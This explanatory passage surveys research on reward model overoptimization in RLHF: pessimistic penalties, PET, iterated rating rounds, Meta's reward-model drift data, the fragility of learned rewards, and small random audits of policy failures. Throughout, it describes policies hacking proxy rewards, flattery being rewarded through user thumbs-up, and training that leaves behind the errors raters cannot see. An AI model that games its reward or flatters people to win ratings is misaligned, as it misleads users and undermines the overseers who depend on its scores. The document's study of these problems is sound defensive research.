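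The success of the penalty alone is also little evidence of where the reward model can be trusted. The penalty selects the response most like the policy's usual output, which works when usual answers are right more often than unusual ones. Like InfoRM's distance, it measures resemblance to a policy's responses, not to responses that people rated.

Yu and colleagues also prove that the penalty helps in a simplified setting, where responses are Gaussian vectors and both the true reward and the score are linear. The score is exact on a familiar subspace V and errs only in directions outside V. A predictor trained only on V has an error that grows with distance from V, so a large enough λ cancels the spurious part of the score. The loss against the best of the N responses then stays below a fixed limit as N grows, even though the best response keeps improving.

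Plain best-of-N instead loses a constant fraction of the achievable gain. If the spurious part of the score varies as much as the true reward, best-of-N gets 1/√2, or 71%, of that gain at every N. Its true reward keeps rising with N in this model, so the theorem doesn't reproduce the decline that the penalty is supposed to prevent. The assumptions also remove the two usual objections to pessimism. It can't miss errors on familiar responses, because the reward model makes no errors in V, and it loses nothing by discouraging unfamiliar features, because the true reward depends only on V.

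### Training the reward model against its own optimizer

A 2025 method called PET (pessimistic reward fine-tuning) needs neither an ensemble nor a separate penalty. It changes the reward model itself. After ordinary training on comparisons, PET draws a set of responses to each prompt, 64 in the main experiments, and finds the one that the current reward model scores highest. It then lowers that response's score relative to a response from the reference policy, while a second term preserves the fit to the ratings. In symbols, it searches for the reward r that minimizes

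(average r of best-of-N − average r of the reference policy) + β · (loss on the ratings).

In the earlier example, prose responses A and B score 1 and 0, lists C and D score 2 and 0, and nobody compared a list with prose. Suppose the reference policy writes all four equally often, and best-of-N always chooses among all four. The best response then scores 2 and the average is 0.75, a gap of 1.25. Lowering both lists' scores by 1 leaves the loss on the ratings unchanged and narrows the gap to 0.75, because C now ties with A at 1 and the average is 0.25. Lowering them further would widen the gap again, since the average would keep falling while A stayed at 1. PET therefore stops when switching from prose to lists no longer raises the best score.

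PET also has a single-policy guarantee. It assumes that the network can represent the true reward exactly, and its bound contains a factor of (1 + e^R)², which is about 22,000 if scores can reach R = 5. The guarantee covers policies that select by best-of-N, but the main experiments used PPO.

Those experiments trained models with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. A larger language model compared each summary with one written by a person:

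| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against people | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| PET | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, PPO collapsed with the ordinary reward model but not with PET. This is a demanding test because PET had trained against best-of-64, which is only 3.2 nats from its base policy, while PPO moved 114 nats away. The theorem does not predict that PET's reward would remain reliable at that distance.

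PET's developers conclude that KL limits are needlessly strict because they exclude good policies along with bad ones. The last two rows support this, since the same reward produced better summaries without the KL penalty, although the experiment tested only one penalty weight. But an ordinary reward model with the usual KL penalty did almost as well with a twelfth of the divergence. Averaged over two runs, it won 40.5% of comparisons with human-written summaries, while PET without the penalty won 41.4%. In direct comparisons, PET beat the ordinary method on 57% of prompts and DPO on 51%.

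A large divergence also doesn't prove that the summaries were novel. If the reference policy is equally likely to give any of e⁵⁰ summaries, a policy that always gives the same one of them is 50 nats away, even if that summary is ordinary. Some of the 114 nats may reflect lower variety.

PET's advantage was less stable on a second task, in which the policy continued film reviews in a positive tone. In the first run, PET reached 98.3%, compared with 95.0% for DPO. PET's average over two runs was 96.1%, so its second run must have been near 94%, below DPO. In a best-of-N test, PET raised the win rate over the ordinary reward model's from 28.4% to 38.2% with 16 draws, but only from 34.2% to 36.8% with 128. The ordinary reward model was still improving at 128 draws, so this test doesn't show that PET prevents a decline.

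### Missed errors and forbidden answers

Critics of pessimism argue that its penalties miss the errors that matter most and that it suppresses good behavior simply because the behavior is new.

The first complaint is well supported for ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues found it with human ratings and separately pretrained models, which gave the members a better chance to disagree than in most ensembles. Prediction error does not depend on disagreement, but it misses mistakes on responses that look ordinary. PET can lower any score that its search finds to be too high, even if five separate models would have agreed on it. However, it can do so with little loss of fit to the ratings only where they don't constrain the score. If raters consistently prefer confident mistakes to honest uncertainty, correcting the score would worsen the fit, and all these methods would learn the raters' preference.

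There is less direct evidence for the second complaint. On GSM8K at N = 512, the best mixture scored 81.0%. Using only the penalty scored about one point lower, at 79.8%, while the reward model alone scored about ten points lower, at 71.2%. Coste and colleagues similarly warn that taking the lowest score can reduce performance, but in their experiments it matched or beat a single proxy.

These tasks are a weak test of the complaint, though, because a typical answer is often good enough. Suppose a problem requires a method that the policy tries once in 500 attempts. Best-of-512 has a 64% chance of drawing at least one response that uses it, and an accurate reward model would select that response. A penalty on unusual responses would tend to reject it, even though finding such answers is a main reason to draw 512 responses.

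Adjusting the penalty cannot resolve both complaints using the ratings alone. In the length example, raters saw nothing longer than 300 words, and a 300-word response is worth 6. Beyond that length, the true reward might fall, making a 1,000-word response worth −8, or keep rising, making it worth 20. The ratings are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only the ratings makes the same choice in both. Choosing the long response loses 14 points if the reward falls, and choosing the 300-word response loses 14 if it rises.

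Although the losses are equal in size, they affect users differently. The cautious choice gives up a possible improvement but keeps a response whose quality raters have checked. The bold choice can leave users with something far worse than they already had. This favors pessimism when a bad response does serious harm, and some risk when people can easily discard a bad draft. Ratings of a few long responses would show whether they are better or worse than the response raters have already checked.

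## Rating what the optimized policy produces

Penalties and support constraints keep a policy near responses that people have already rated. A developer can also let the policy move away from those responses, then ask people to rate what it writes. In theory and in experiments, these new ratings correct a reward model where the optimizer was exploiting it, and rating a random sample of outputs gives the simplest guarantee available. But the ratings apply to the policy that wrote those outputs, so they can mislead once training continues or a different agent learns from the same reward.

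### How one round of ratings improves the next

Suppose a policy answers a prompt with response A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time. Of 1,000 pairs drawn from it, about 20 compare A with B, and the rest compare a response with itself. If raters prefer B and training raises its probability to 20%, the next 1,000 pairs contain about 320 useful comparisons.

Kim and colleagues, who proved the limit on offline learning mentioned earlier, call this coverage improvement. They analyze DPO in rounds, where each round draws pairs from the current policy, labels them and fits the next policy to the new labels. If every batch is large enough, the error in the policy's parameters shrinks by a constant factor per round, down to a floor of about R/√n for batches of n comparisons. This floor doesn't depend on how well the original policy covered the ideal one. To bring the error below ε, the method needs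 on the order of

max( R²/ε², C · log(R/ε) )

comparisons in total, while offline learning needs C/ε² in the worst case. With R = 10, C = e¹⁰ and ε = 0.1, that is about 100,000 against 2.2 million, ignoring constants and minor logarithmic factors.

"Large enough" means each batch must exceed a threshold that grows with C. If the starting policy wrote B once in a million responses, 1,000 pairs would almost certainly not include it, and the second round would be no better than the first. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) makes the same objection to relying on a policy's own randomness. Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution designed to cover every direction in feature space, which removes C from the bound and takes only two rounds. But designing that distribution requires considering every possible response to each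 prompt, which is impractical for long texts.

The convergence theorem assumes Bradley–Terry raters, exact labels, and a linear softmax policy that can represent the ideal policy exactly. If the labeler has a bias, the policy converges to the biased preferences. The theorem's constants are also so large that, with 4,096 features, the required batch is on the order of 50 billion comparisons before multiplying by C. The theorem therefore explains a trend but can't be used to decide how many ratings to buy.

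In the experiments, reward models supplied the labels. Three on-policy rounds raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 32.0% to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%. Three passes over a fixed dataset reached 41.3%.

### Four rounds against a gold model

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether repeated rating stops overoptimization. In each of four rounds, they generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions with the latest policy and labeled the pairs with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They then trained a new proxy and optimized a 410-million-parameter policy against it.

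In the first round, the gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats of KL divergence. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances. More data can't fully explain this, because proxies trained on only the latest 1,000 pairs also prevented the collapse. Training on the pairs from every round worked better still.

The most robust starting point for each round was the original policy. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The proxies had improved, but too late to help a policy that had already lost much of its variety.

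Gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores drifted apart again at high KL divergence. The order of the steps would suggest this, since the gold model labels the previous policy's responses and PPO then changes the policy, leaving the ratings one step behind.

### What developers have reported

Developers have commonly refreshed the reward model for years. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of open models, describes how Meta collected new comparisons of the latest chat model's outputs to keep the reward model "on-distribution". It gathered over 1.4 million comparisons and trained five successive RLHF versions. The third version learned only from samples of the second and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions fixed this, much as pooling helped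 Wolf and colleagues. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that developers using RLHF in production keep updating the data and the reward models.

A more recent Meta report shows how quickly a reward model can go out of date. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They retrained the reward model as new comparisons arrived and tested each version on every batch. These are the accuracies on comparisons where raters judged the end of an existing conversation:

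| Reward model trained on data through | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A reward model that was right 72% of the time was only slightly better than chance a month later. When raters chatted with the model live, the September version scored between 50% and 51% on all three later batches. The table shows that accuracy on one month's data is a poor predictor of accuracy on the next month's, but it doesn't isolate the effect of optimization, because the product and its prompts were also changing.

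Optimization went too far in version 12. On user conversations, the reward model scored its responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%. On internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. In a week-long test with real users, a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta has since kept the reward model's win rate below 65%, a sensible warning threshold based on eight deployments and one clear failure. Engagement is also a poor measure of users' interests, so these tests would not detect a model that holds people's attention at their expense.

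Users' reactions can supply fresh ratings, but a model trained to predict them can learn to reward flattery. Nie and colleagues found this with thumbs-up ratings, which people tend to give at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. They use the model's predictions to help select training examples, but not directly in reinforcement learning.

### A fresh agent on an old reward

A reward model that works well for training one agent can fail when used to train another. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated running robot alongside a reward model, using 2,000 comparisons labeled according to the true reward. They then froze the reward model and trained new agents on it from scratch.

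With the number of comparisons held fixed, giving the original agent more training between rounds of comparisons improved its true reward but made the new agents worse. With more training, most of the compared behavior was already good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model then learned too little about the progression from bad behavior to good, which a randomly initialized agent has to go through.

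Another kind of failure occurred in a gridworld with two rooms. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner room, so the data contain little about the outer one. The reward model sometimes assigned very high rewards to the outer room by accident, and some new agents went there and earned almost no actual reward. Averaging five reward models reduced these falsely high rewards, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. In a smaller gridworld, extra training of the original agent caused no such harm, so the effect depends on the setting.

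For a certificate, this means that good results with one optimizer don't carry over to another. An error bound that holds throughout a region applies to any agent within it, but each new agent must be shown to stay there. Good behavior by the original policy isn't enough to establish such a region. Even the same algorithm can fail from a different starting point, because it passes through behavior that raters never saw. This may be part of why pooling old and new comparisons helped Wolf and colleagues, who got their best policies by restarting training from the same point each round.

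### Does caution beforehand make hacking worse?

*Pessimism's Paradox* reports that stricter offline training led to more reward hacking once online training began. The experiment used three copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each trained offline with DPO at a different KL weight β (0.31, 1.00 or 2.38). Each copy then learned online from the average score of three smaller reward models on grade-school math problems, with exact-answer accuracy as the true reward.

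The paper measures hacking by the Goodhart gap, which is the proxy score divided by its starting value, minus accuracy divided by its starting value. Summed over the training steps where it was positive, the gap was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 in order of increasing β. The paper links strict training to less varied responses and more uncertain reward models. Its proposed explanation is that the optimizer exploits this uncertainty.

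The rank correlation between β and hacking is 1.0, but it is based on only three conditions, which can be ranked in six ways. If β had no effect, this order would occur by chance one time in six. The paper calls the result significant at the 5% level, but a ranking of three conditions cannot reach that level.

The measurements also give the mechanism little support. Before online training, the three policies had almost the same entropy, about 0.81 to 0.82. The appendix derives that entropy rises with β, whereas the mechanism requires it to fall. β also set the strength of the penalty during online training, so the policies differed in more than their offline training.

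The gap may be misleading. It was mostly negative, and at β = 0.31 it reached about −3 million. If the first batch contained no correct answers, the formula divides later accuracy by a tiny constant, which gives numbers of that size. Any later correct answer would then make the gap hugely negative, and the total would count that step as free of hacking. The low figure for the least cautious policy could therefore be due to chance in its first batch. The hypothesis deserves a test with more values of β and several runs of each, but so far it is no reason to avoid cautious offline training.

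### Three hundred clean outputs

A developer can estimate how often a finished policy fails without using the reward model. The developer freezes the policy, draws 300 prompts at random from the kind it will face, and asks raters to mark each answer as acceptable or a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% at p = 1%. So if the raters find no failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

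If n outputs contain no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. One failure among 300 outputs raises the limit to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. The calculation requires only independent random samples from the right prompts and raters who recognize a failure, without features, density estimates or a smoothness assumption.

Three hundred ratings are far fewer than the thousands that a region-based certificate may need, such as the 4,750 in the earlier example of conformal policy control, but the outputs to be rated must be sampled at random. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes a method that reduces the number of comparisons needed to train a reward model by choosing the most informative ones from a fixed pool. Ratings chosen this way are good for training but can't be used for an audit, because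 they don't represent the policy's ordinary output.

Noisy ratings add to the work. When Nie and colleagues tested reward models on single ratings, training barely improved accuracy, from 59.0% to at most 60.2%. On pairs where three raters agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%. Noise also causes false alarms in an audit. If raters wrongly flag 2% of good answers, even a perfect policy has only a 0.2% chance of getting no flags, so someone has to review each flagged answer.

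### Further training, rare failures and blind spots

An audit applies to one policy. If the audited policy fails 1% of the time and training moves it by only 0.1 nats of KL divergence, the new failure rate could be as high as 8%. If the probability ratios between the new and old policies are capped at two, the failure rate can at most double. A valid region-based certificate, by contrast, covers any later policy that stays in the region.

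Repeated audits also need larger samples. A policy with a 1% failure rate passes about one audit in twenty, so a developer who audits 20 such versions, planning to release one that passes, has a 63% chance of finding one. Keeping that chance at 5% requires about 600 clean outputs per version.

Small audits usually miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers has a 97% chance of not appearing in a sample of 300, yet it would occur about 100 times in a million answers. Ruling out a failure rate that high takes about 30,000 outputs with no failures. A region-based certificate could in principle exclude such failures before any are observed, but only if its error bound holds for every response, because a bound on average error can miss them as easily as a small audit can.

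Neither approach helps with errors that raters can't see. If raters notice only half of all failures, 300 outputs with no reported failures still show that the true rate is below 2%. But if they never notice a certain kind of failure, such as a convincing but false citation that nobody looks up, the audit can't measure how common it is. A region-based certificate has the same limitation if its error bound treats those ratings as the truth. Training on fresh ratings can make the problem worse, because it removes the mistakes that raters catch and leaves, or rewards, the ones they miss. Raters need more time, relevant expertise or a way to check answers against outside evidence, because more ratings of the same kind won't reveal these errors.
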